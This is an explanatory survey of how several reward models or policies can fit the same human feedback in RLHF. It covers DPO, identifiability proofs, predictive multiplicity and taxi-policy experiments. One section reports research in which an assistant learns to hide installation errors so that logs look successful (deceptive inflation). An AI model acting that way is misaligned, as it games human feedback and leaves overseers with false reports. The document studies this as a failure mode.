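# When several reward models or policies fit the same human feedback equally well

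## How human feedback trains a model, and how several models can fit it equally well

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to behave in ways that people can recognise as good but cannot write down as a formula. People compare, rate or demonstrate responses. Developers use this feedback to fit a reward model, which scores how good a response is, and then train the system to produce responses that score highly. The system's policy is the rule by which it acts. For a language model, the policy consists of the probabilities it gives to the possible responses to a prompt.

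Human judgments cover only a small part of what a system will later encounter. Many reward models can match them equally well and still give very different scores to a response that nobody judged. Policies that match the judgments equally well can also behave differently in cases that nobody judged. A developer normally deploys just one. Researchers have studied how much feedback can determine in principle and how much models that fit it equally well differ in practice, and they have proposed rules for choosing among them.

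### From comparisons to a policy

For language models the usual feedback is a comparison: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every response a score r and ties the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Under the formula, people pick A half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when A's score is 1 higher, and 95% of the time when it is 3 higher. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the reward model often starts as a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

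Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. The gap between A and C must also equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which is an assumption about people that real preferences can break. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even preferences with a consistent order may have no scores that fit them exactly, and that a larger network does not fix this. Several reward models can fit equally well even when the formula is exactly right, so the example below assumes that it is.

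With a reward model in hand, developers optimise the policy. A reward model is most reliable near the responses that people judged, so chasing its score without limit is risky. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(policy / reference) over the policy's own responses, multiplied by a constant β. The best policy for "average reward minus penalty" has an exact form:

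policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where y is a response and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (The reason is short. Call the right-hand side q. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and q, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide.) A small β lets the reward dominate, while a large one holds the policy near the reference. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model, so developers approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, classically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chapter on human feedback in a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still follows this route.

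### Three responses, one of them never judged

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People compare A with B many times and choose A 73% of the time. Nobody compares C with A or B. The reference policy gives A and B 49% each and C the remaining 2%. β is 0.5.

Two reward models fit this feedback. One of them, r, gives (A, B, C) the scores (1, 0, −1). The other, r′, gives them (1, 0, 3). Both put A ahead of B by 1, both predict that people choose A 73% of the time, and their fit to the data is identical to the last decimal place. The formula for the best policy then gives:

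| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Reward r | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Policy optimised for r | 88% | 12% | 0.07% |
| Reward r′ | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy optimised for r′ | 30% | 4% | 66% |

So C either almost disappears or becomes the most common response, depending on a score for which there is no evidence. The effect is this large because the exponential multiplies C's weight by exp(6), about 403, under r′, but multiplies A's by only exp(2), about 7.4. Doubling β to 1 would reduce C's share under r′ to 18%, which is still nine times its share in the reference policy.

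Optimising for the wrong reward can make a policy worse than the untrained reference policy. If people really want r, the policy optimised for r′ earns an average reward of −0.37, while the reference policy earns 0.47. If they want r′, the policy optimised for r earns 0.88, although 2.28 was achievable.

### Training the policy without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without first training a reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward of a response equals β log(policy / reference) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels, and the probability of preferring A to B can be written in terms of the policy and the reference alone.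 DPO still does not fill the gap in the feedback. In the example, its loss depends only on the ratio of A to B, and is lowest when A is about 7.4 times as likely as B. Both optimised policies in the table meet that condition, as does a policy that gives C 99%, provided that A and B split the last 1% in the right ratio.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then optimising it also minimises the DPO loss, but that other policies can minimise it too. Their counterexample also has three responses and a single comparison, but its reference policy never produces the third response. A policy that produces the third response 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replies that in actual DPO training, a response with zero probability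 under the reference policy stays at zero. This answers the counterexample but doesn't help with C, which starts at 2%, and language models give nearly every string of text some probability, however small. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, in which DPO raised one response outside the comparisons from 11% to 23%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found a similar shift. The combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually fell during DPO training, so responses outside the comparisons must have gained probability.

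### Names and measures for the problem

Statisticians described this situation well before anyone trained a chatbot. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. One of Breiman's examples is predicting an outcome from five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and Breiman gave three equations that share almost no variables but have errors within 1% of each other. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, as a result, a statistician cannot tell from the data which model generated them.

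The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is at most ε above the lowest loss any model of that kind achieves. The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. For reward models, the natural loss measures how improbable the recorded choices are under the Bradley-Terry formula. Both r and r′ belong to the Rashomon set even when ε is zero.

Models can belong to the same set without disagreeing about anything that matters. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) gave the name predictive multiplicity to the case where models in the set make conflicting predictions for the same input, and proposed two ways to measure it. Both start from a baseline model, the one a developer would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of inputs for which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change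 if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. Ambiguity is usually larger, because different models may contradict the baseline on different inputs. Marx and colleagues construct an example with 100 data points and four classifiers, each right on 75 points. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but ambiguity is 100% because at least one of the other three contradicts the baseline on every point.

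Real data gave less extreme but still large values. On 5,380 US criminal-justice records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected, the best linear classifier for predicting rearrest was wrong 32.7% of the time. Marx and colleagues used exact optimisation to search all linear classifiers within one percentage point of that error rate, and found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. When they instead trained 1,100 models in the ordinary way, with varying settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. Retraining a model and counting disagreements therefore gives a lower bound, which may be well below the true value. This matters for large neural networks, because nobody can search the full set and retraining is the only practical method.

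Reward models output scores rather than labels. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measures to predicted probabilities by counting a prediction as changed only when it moves by at least a chosen amount. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) allows any measure of behaviour. Two models count as equally good if they are close on every performance metric the developer cares about, and they exhibit multiplicity if they are also far apart on some other metric. This definition covers policies too, for which the other metric might be how often each one produces C.

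Whether r and r′ agree depends on which pairs are counted. They agree on A against B, the only pair that people compared. Across all three possible pairs, they disagree on two, because r′ ranks C above both A and B while r ranks it below both. A held-out test set drawn from the same source as the training comparisons would contain only the pair on which they agree.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this last situation and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score alike on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the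 order of the data. On the standard ImageNet test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some drop was expected, but the spread was also more than twenty times as wide. If the training images had led every copy to make the same mistakes, their accuracy would have fallen by similar amounts. A developer could not have used the standard test to pick the robust copies, because accuracy on it was at best weakly related to accuracy on the altered images. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, later applied the concept to reward models trained on identical preferences.

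### Where the multiplicity comes from

Several models can fit the same feedback equally well because that kind of feedback could never distinguish between them, because there is too little of it, or because training involves chance. Developers need to know which cause applies, since more data fixes only some of them.

More comparisons between A and B would not help determine C's score, because they are the wrong kind of feedback. A million of them would pin down r(A) − r(B) to several decimals and leave r(C) as unconstrained as before. Comparing C with B would settle it, and because Bradley-Terry differences add up, there would be no need to compare C with A as well. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, case numbers grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the inverse of the average length of infection. Early case counts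 determine only that difference, so many pairs of transmission rate and infection length fit them equally well, and some of those pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, and there are formal theorems about when this is the case.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding 5 to all three scores gives a different reward model but, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the same optimal policy. (Such constants do cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the lowest score across models is meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary constant, and they adjust the training to remove the constants.) The reward models r and r′ differ only in their scores for C, so adding a constant to all three scores cannot turn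 one into the other.

A modeller can always force a single answer, for example by preferring small scores, which would set r(C) to about 0. *Position* (2026), a paper about scientific modelling, explains that such a constraint can shrink a Rashomon set (the models that fit the data about equally well), but even infinite data from the same instrument cannot separate mechanisms that would produce identical measurements. Setting r(C) to 0 would be a convention and would not show what people think of C.

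Too little feedback is a milder problem. Suppose people compared A and B only ten times and chose A seven times. The best estimate of r(A) − r(B) is then 0.85, but a rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2, so B may well be the better response. Optimisation widens the range further: at β = 0.5, the policy would make A anywhere from about a third as likely as B to eighty times as likely. If people made 1,000 comparisons and chose A in 731 of them, the interval would narrow to between 0.86 and 1.14. Ganesh and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning in general. They separate information lost because a sample is finite, which better data can recover, from information already lost when someone reduced the world to a particular kind of data.

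Even when the feedback is fixed, models can still differ by chance. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) note that two runs on the same dataset can yield models that disagree if training is random and the family of models is non-convex, as neural networks are. They also prove that disagreement must be small once doubling the size of the model barely reduces its error. But this guarantee covers only the average disagreement over inputs from the training distribution, where C never appears.

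Different sources of randomness in training have different effects. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small classifiers and varied one random element at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer models within the tolerance than varying the other elements did, but those models disagreed more. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice between them matters.

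In practice these causes work together. If the reward model in the example were a plain table with one adjustable score per response, comparisons between A and B would change only the scores of A and B, and r(C) would keep its initial value, which the random seed set. A real reward model is a network that shares its weights across responses, so training on A and B also changes r(C), by an amount that depends on how the network represents the three responses. That representation comes largely from the base model, the pretrained model that developers fine-tune into a reward model. The resulting score for C may be accurate if C resembles responses that people judged, but the comparisons between A and B cannot show whether it is.

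## What has been proved about how far feedback determines the reward

In the example, r and r′ fit the feedback equally well because nobody compared C with anything. Even if people compared every pair of responses as many times as the developer liked, the feedback would not fully determine the reward. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants the reward for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much several kinds of feedback leave undetermined when the data is unlimited and people behave exactly as the learning algorithm assumes. Most of their results are reassuring as long as the environment stays the same. Results for changing environments or imperfect raters are much less reassuring.

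### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues describe a kind of feedback as a function f. Its input is a reward function, and its output is everything that unlimited feedback of that kind would reveal if that reward function were the true one. They describe the developer's purpose as another function, g, which takes a reward function and returns whatever the developer wants to compute from it, usually the best policy. Each function sorts the possible reward functions into classes, with two in the same class if the output is the same for both. Unlimited data leads a learning algorithm to the right class under f, but gives no reason to prefer one member of that class to another. The ambiguity is harmless exactly when

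f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all reward functions R₁ and R₂.

In the example, f returns the share of people who choose A over B, and g returns the policy optimised for the reward. f returns 73% for both r and r′, but the policy from g chooses C 0.07% of the time for r and 66% of the time for r′, so the ambiguity is harmful. If people also compared B with C, they would choose B 73% of the time under r and 5% of the time under r′, which would put r and r′ in different classes. Any two reward functions still in the same class would then differ only by a constant, which has no effect on g.

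The definition implies that anything a developer computes from the output of f is at least as ambiguous as f itself. It also implies that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than either alone whenever each resolves an ambiguity that the other does not.

### Two changes that leave the best policy alone

The theorems concern systems that act over many steps. An environment consists of states and actions, and at each step the system takes an action in its current state and moves to a next state, possibly at random. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

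Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every step. The first step of a run gains γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second gains γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting. The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state, so the return of the whole run changes by −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Two reward functions that look very different can therefore favour the same behaviour, such as one that rewards only arrival at a goal and one that rewards progress along the way.

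S′-redistribution (S′ is the usual symbol for the next state) changes the rewards attached to different next states but keeps their average the same for each action in each state. If an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal chance, the rewards (1, 1) and (4, −2) both average 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both. The change is impossible if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If every action has only one possible result, redistribution can change only the rewards of steps that never happen. This is the case for a language model writing a response, since adding a given word to the text so far always produces the same new text, but an agent that browses the web or runs code on a live system can get different results from the same action.

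### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved the following for a fixed environment.

| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Every change that keeps the same optimal actions | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
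| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of partial runs | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of partial runs | At least the scale of the reward; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell, who first formalised it in 2000, noted that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so that an action the expert never takes must be worse. Many reward functions still fit the demonstrations under this assumption, but they all have the same optimal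 policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, outside trivially small environments, there are always reward functions that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. This matters in practice because reinforcement learning often stops short of an optimal policy. Demonstrations from a noisily rational expert, who takes better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, determine the whole ranking. An expert who errs in this way is more informative than one who never errs, because the frequency of each error depends on how much reward it loses.

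The same holds for comparisons. If people choose one run over another with probability P = sigmoid(difference in return), as in the Bradley-Terry model, then log(P / (1 − P)) gives the difference back exactly. For partial runs, the proof compares a single step with an empty run, whose return is zero. If people choose the step 73% of the time, its reward is 1. (No developer collects comparisons with an empty run. The more realistic theorem is the one for complete runs, and what it leaves open is harmless too.)

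When people compare outcomes without error, their answers reveal only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. For example, suppose that in a one-step environment a safe action earns 2 and a risky one earns 3 or 0 with equal chance. Error-free comparisons would rank the three outcomes correctly, but rewards of 10, 2 and 0 would produce the same ranking. The risky action averages 1.5 under the original rewards and 5 under the new ones, so the best action changes from the safe one to the risky one.

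Whether the scale of the reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Multiplying every reward by 2 doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return. But RLHF subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for leaving the reference policy, so the optimal policy depends on r/β. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. In the example, replacing (1, 0, −1) with (2, 0, −2) raises the share of A from 88% to 98%. Bradley-Terry comparisons fix the scale, but only under the assumption that the noise in people's choices has a known size.

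*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It studies reward models that give each response both a mean score and a standard deviation, a natural way to represent disagreement among people. The probability of preferring A to B depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes no prediction, so comparisons alone no longer fix the scale.

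Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels per response, each recording whether its quality exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose judgments of a response's quality follow a normal distribution, with 84% above a threshold of 0 and 50% above a threshold of 1. The mean is then 1, because half the judgments fall on each side of it, and the standard deviation is 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below its mean. Fang and colleagues proved that two thresholds are always enough. In their experiments, however, the labels came from external reward models and language-model judges, so the scale came from other models rather than from the people who made the comparisons. Such labels could also constrain C's reward without comparing C to anything, but only if someone labeled C.

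### A separate constant for every prompt

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves both the fit and the best policy unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts because people almost never compare responses to different prompts. In the formula for the best policy, adding a constant c multiplies both each response's weight and the normalising number Z by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this for the objective used in RLHF, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves it for a related objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to a reference. Both also cover rankings of more than two responses. The prompt constant is a case of potential shaping in which the prompt is the starting state and the return changes by an amount that depends only on where the run starts. In the theorem of Skalse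 and colleagues, the constant has to be the same for every starting state because their raters also compare runs that start in different states.

This freedom is harmless when a policy is optimised on one reward model, but not for every use of the scores. Discarding all responses that score below a fixed number relies on a part of the score that the comparisons don't determine, and so does taking the lowest score from several reward models. The usual fix is to set the score of one reference response per prompt. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, only one reward function then maximises the likelihood of the comparisons (assuming, again, that they cover the other responses). Unlike setting r(C) to 0 in the example, this convention is harmless, because every alternative convention leads to the same policy.

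### Learned rewards in a changed environment

All the guarantees so far assume that the developer uses the reward in the environment where people gave the feedback. But developers often use it elsewhere. They may learn a reward in a simulator and use it in the real world, or learn it from one version of a system and apply it to the next.

In the earlier example, an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal chance, so it is worth 1 under both (1, 1) and (4, −2). An expert choosing between this action and an alternative worth 0 will therefore behave the same way under both rewards. If the environment changes so that s₂ follows 90% of the time, the action is still worth 1 under (1, 1), but under (4, −2) it is worth 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and the alternative is better. A developer who learned (1, 1) from the demonstrations when the truth was (4, −2) would deploy a harmful policy, and no number of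 demonstrations in the old environment could have revealed the error.

Comparisons of single runs would have distinguished rewards of (1, 1) for s₁ and s₂ from rewards of (4, −2). People who compare a run ending in s₁ with one ending in s₂ split evenly if the rewards are (1, 1), but choose s₁ 99.8% of the time if they are (4, −2). Their choices depend on the rewards of the outcomes that occurred, while demonstrations reveal only the average reward over possible outcomes.

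Skalse and colleagues proved that the failure is general. Let an action's possible next states have different probabilities in the old and new environments. For any number L, there is a reward function that demonstrations in the old environment cannot distinguish from the truth, and that makes the expected reward of the action equal to L in the new one. The proof is a pair of linear equations. In the example the rewards x₁ and x₂ must satisfy

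0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1 and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ = L.

The two rows of probabilities differ and each sums to 1, so neither is a multiple of the other and a solution always exists. For L = 100, the solution is x₁ = −122.75 and x₂ = 124.75.

Skalse and Abate proved the stronger result that even the slightest change in the environment's probabilities removes the guarantee completely. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well can be as much as 1 apart in the new environment. The effect is often smaller in practice, because a slight change in the probabilities makes a big difference only when the rewards are large. If the chance of s₂ rises only from 50% to 51%, making the action worth −1.4 requires rewards of 121 and −119. A developer who knew that every reward lies between −5 and 5 could be sure that the action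 is still worth between 0.92 and 1.08. The theorem applies to developers who know of no such limit, and they can't learn one from the demonstrations.

A change of discount causes similar trouble, because the terms in potential shaping cancel only for the discount used in the shaping. If the reward includes shaping for γ = 0.9 and the developer applies it with γ = 0.99, each visit to a state s after the start adds a leftover reward of (0.9 − 0.99) × Φ(s). With Φ(s) = 100, that is a penalty of 9 per visit, even if the state is a good one.

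One remedy is to observe the expert in more than one environment. Demonstrations with s₂ at 50% and at 90% give two equations for the two unknown rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact condition under which two environments determine the reward up to a constant. In one of its examples, the condition holds and the learned reward explains both experts almost perfectly, but the resulting policy still does badly in a third environment. The two-outcome case suggests how this can happen. With s₂ at 50% and 51%, the equations are nearly the same, so an error of 0.05 in the second average shifts the estimate of x₂ by 2.5, compared with about 0.06 when s₂ is at 50% and 90%.

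### People who make systematic mistakes

The theorems also assume that the developer knows how people turn what they want into what they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It splits a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is what the person does. Any reward function fits any behaviour when it is paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces that behaviour. In the example, people who choose A 73% of the time may value A more by 1 and usually choose well, or value B more by 1 and usually choose badly. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because the result holds even when their behaviour is completely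 known.

The usual answer to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that it doesn't rescue the inference. Here are three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does
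- a planner that seeks the smallest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the person does

A short program can build any of these pairs from the behaviour. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. If a planner p and reward R fit, then −R also fits when paired with a planner that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The flip adds only a few symbols, but under the new pair the person wants exactly the opposite.

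These results are proved for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The remaining claim, that the sensible description of a person is clearly longer than the absurd ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that human biases are intricate, that cultures and individuals differ in what they call rational, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule. This evidence shows that the sensible description is long, but the absurd ones must also produce human behaviour, which itself takes a long program. The shortest such program might work through the person's real goals and biases, in which case the absurd descriptions would be slightly longer than the sensible one. The same kind of argument might also count against simplicity in physics, since a physicist could treat the whole history of the universe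 as a law of nature and leave the initial conditions blank. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A fair reply on Armstrong and Mindermann's behalf is that a physicist can be content with any theory that predicts correctly, whereas all of these descriptions predict the same behaviour and the developer needs the division into goals and mistakes itself.

Negation is harder to dismiss. If it adds ten bits to the description, a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every bit gives the negated pair about a thousandth of the original's weight. Simplicity may well favour the right sign, then, but no theorem guarantees that the right description is the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to assume something about people that observation cannot supply. Anyone who fits a Bradley-Terry model already does this by assuming that people choose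 the better response more often than not.

For demonstrations, Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong such an assumption can be before it does damage. A developer who assumes a noisily rational expert will still find the right optimal policies as long as the expert has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the developer must be right about everything in the expert's behavior except the amount of noise. A developer who assumes a perfect expert has no margin for error.

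### People who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider people who choose sensibly on incomplete information. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can install a package normally, skip it, or install it with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention the package, the person can't tell whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the assistant skipped it. Lang and colleagues assume that the person forms a belief about what happened and prefers the log with the higher expected return under that belief.

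Standard RLHF then learns how good a run looks. If the person thinks hidden failures are rare, suppressing error messages becomes the optimal policy. Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases in which each state always produces the same observation. They showed that a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of two faults. Either it makes people overestimate its results more than a truly optimal policy would (deceptive inflation), or it gives up some real return so that people underestimate its results less (overjustification). For example, an assistant overjustifies if it proves that it did the work by filling the log with messages the person would rather not read.

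Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF uses the wrong model of the person, so Lang and colleagues asked what a correct model would achieve. Even if the developer knows exactly what the person believes after seeing each log, unlimited comparisons cannot rule out changes to the return function that average to zero under the person's beliefs for every possible observation, provided that some reward function could produce them. For example, suppose a clean log makes the person 80% sure that the installation was normal and 20% sure that it succeeded with errors suppressed. The comparisons reveal only 0.8 × (return of the normal installation) + 0.2 × (return of the suppressed one). Returns of (1, 1) and (0, 5) both give 1, but under (0, 5) the best policy suppresses errors every time.

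The arithmetic is the same as in S′-redistribution, but there the average is over chance in the environment, which the policy cannot influence. Here the average is over a person's uncertainty about what the assistant did, which the assistant controls, so the ambiguity is harmful even in the environment where people gave the feedback.

This ambiguity doesn't always arise. In another example, successful installations leave no trace in the log by default, but rewards belong to individual states and add up along a run, which rules out every change that the comparisons would miss. Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations. Standard RLHF found an optimal policy in none of them, while a version with the correct belief model found one in three of the four. Ambiguity remained in the failed case and in one of the successful ones, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

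Lang and colleagues also proved that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more favorable than the results for demonstrations. But someone still has to specify what the person believes, and they concede that in a complex environment people don't form beliefs about everything that might have happened.

### Many people and a limited number of comparisons

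Feedback for language models normally comes from many people who want different things, and pooling their choices hides how strongly each person feels. In the example, 73% choose A over B. That could be because everyone values A more by 1, or because 80% of people value A more by 2.36 and the other 20% value it less by 15. In the second case, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the larger group chooses A 91% of the time and the smaller group almost never, which again makes 73% overall. Averaged over everyone, A is better by 1 in the first case and worse by 1.1 in the second.

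*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn from comparisons which response has the higher average reward without some information about who made which choice. Ordinary fitting still returns a gap of 1 in both cases. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) also proves that the fitted reward can fail to approach the average reward, even with two people, two responses and unlimited data. If the fitted ranking is wrong, more comparisons would make the developer more confident in it.

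Real data is also limited, whereas the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on complete runs assumes that people compare every pair of possible runs many times. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of just twenty tokens, so nearly all of them, like C, are never compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats as open the question of when "sparse, noisy, and conflicting" comparisons can identify what developers want to learn.

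Even for pairs that people do compare, large reward gaps are hard to measure. If one response's reward is higher by 6, people choose the other about once in 400 comparisons, and if it is higher by 8, about once in 3,000. Hardly any dataset repeats a comparison often enough to tell these rates apart. Yet at β = 0.5, raising the gap from 6 to 8 multiplies the policy's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by exp(4), or about 55. Reward models trained on the same finite set of preferences can therefore disagree even where unlimited data would determine the gap, and experiments are needed to measure how much they disagree.

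## Policies with equal reward and different behaviour in small simulated environments

Proofs about rewards show what feedback can leave undetermined, but not how many different policies a training procedure produces in practice or how differently those policies behave. Researchers can measure both in a small simulation. They can train hundreds of policies, list every state each one can reach, and then change the environment to see which policies still work. The rewards and demonstrations in these experiments come mostly from programs rather than people, but in both cases doing well in training doesn't determine what a policy does elsewhere.

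### One hundred taxi policies trained on the same demonstrations

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, used a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of everything that can happen in a simulation. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy that policy's action in every state, changing only the random seed.

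New passengers appear at random places, so a few test drives could make different policies look alike. The researchers therefore built a complete map for each policy, containing every state it can reach during the five jobs and the probability of every move between states. Two policies with the same map behave identically on the task. The 100 policies fell into ten groups. The largest group contained 82 policies, all of which complete the five jobs with certainty. The other 18 policies fell short, and some never finish five jobs at all. (Gross and colleagues didn't sort the policies by how accurately they copied the data, so these 18 may simply have fitted it less well.)

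The 82 policies still differed internally. For each policy, the researchers measured how strongly the network's output responded to small changes in each of ten inputs, such as the fuel level or the taxi's position, and ranked the inputs by the strength of the response. The policies differed in whether they responded more to fuel or to the taxi's horizontal position. Only 21 of the 82 shared their complete ranking with another policy.

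Gross and colleagues define the Rashomon effect as exactly this combination of identical behaviour and different internals. Their Rashomon set even leaves out a policy whose ranking duplicates that of another member. This is narrower than the usual definition, which doesn't require the models to agree. It also means that their Rashomon set shows no predictive multiplicity on the original task, because its members never choose different actions there. Predictive multiplicity appeared only when the researchers took five policies from the set and asked for more than five jobs:

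| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are exact probabilities of completing all the jobs. An optimal policy completes even ten jobs with certainty. With seven jobs, one of the five policies always succeeds and two always fail. Picking one at random would give an average success rate of 42%, and no test on five jobs could have improved the choice. A majority vote among the five also always succeeds with seven jobs. The experiment doesn't show that the rankings explain the failures. Gross and colleagues leave the link between particular rankings and particular changes in the environment to future work.

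Roboticists face the same problem when they move a policy from a simulator to a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some random seeds produced policies that insert a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This works in simulation but often fails on a real robot, where it needs precise timing. The researchers trained several policies, added random errors to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. This test predicted real-world performance well. They could design the test because they knew roughly how a real robot differs from a simulated one.

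### Removing the variation between runs

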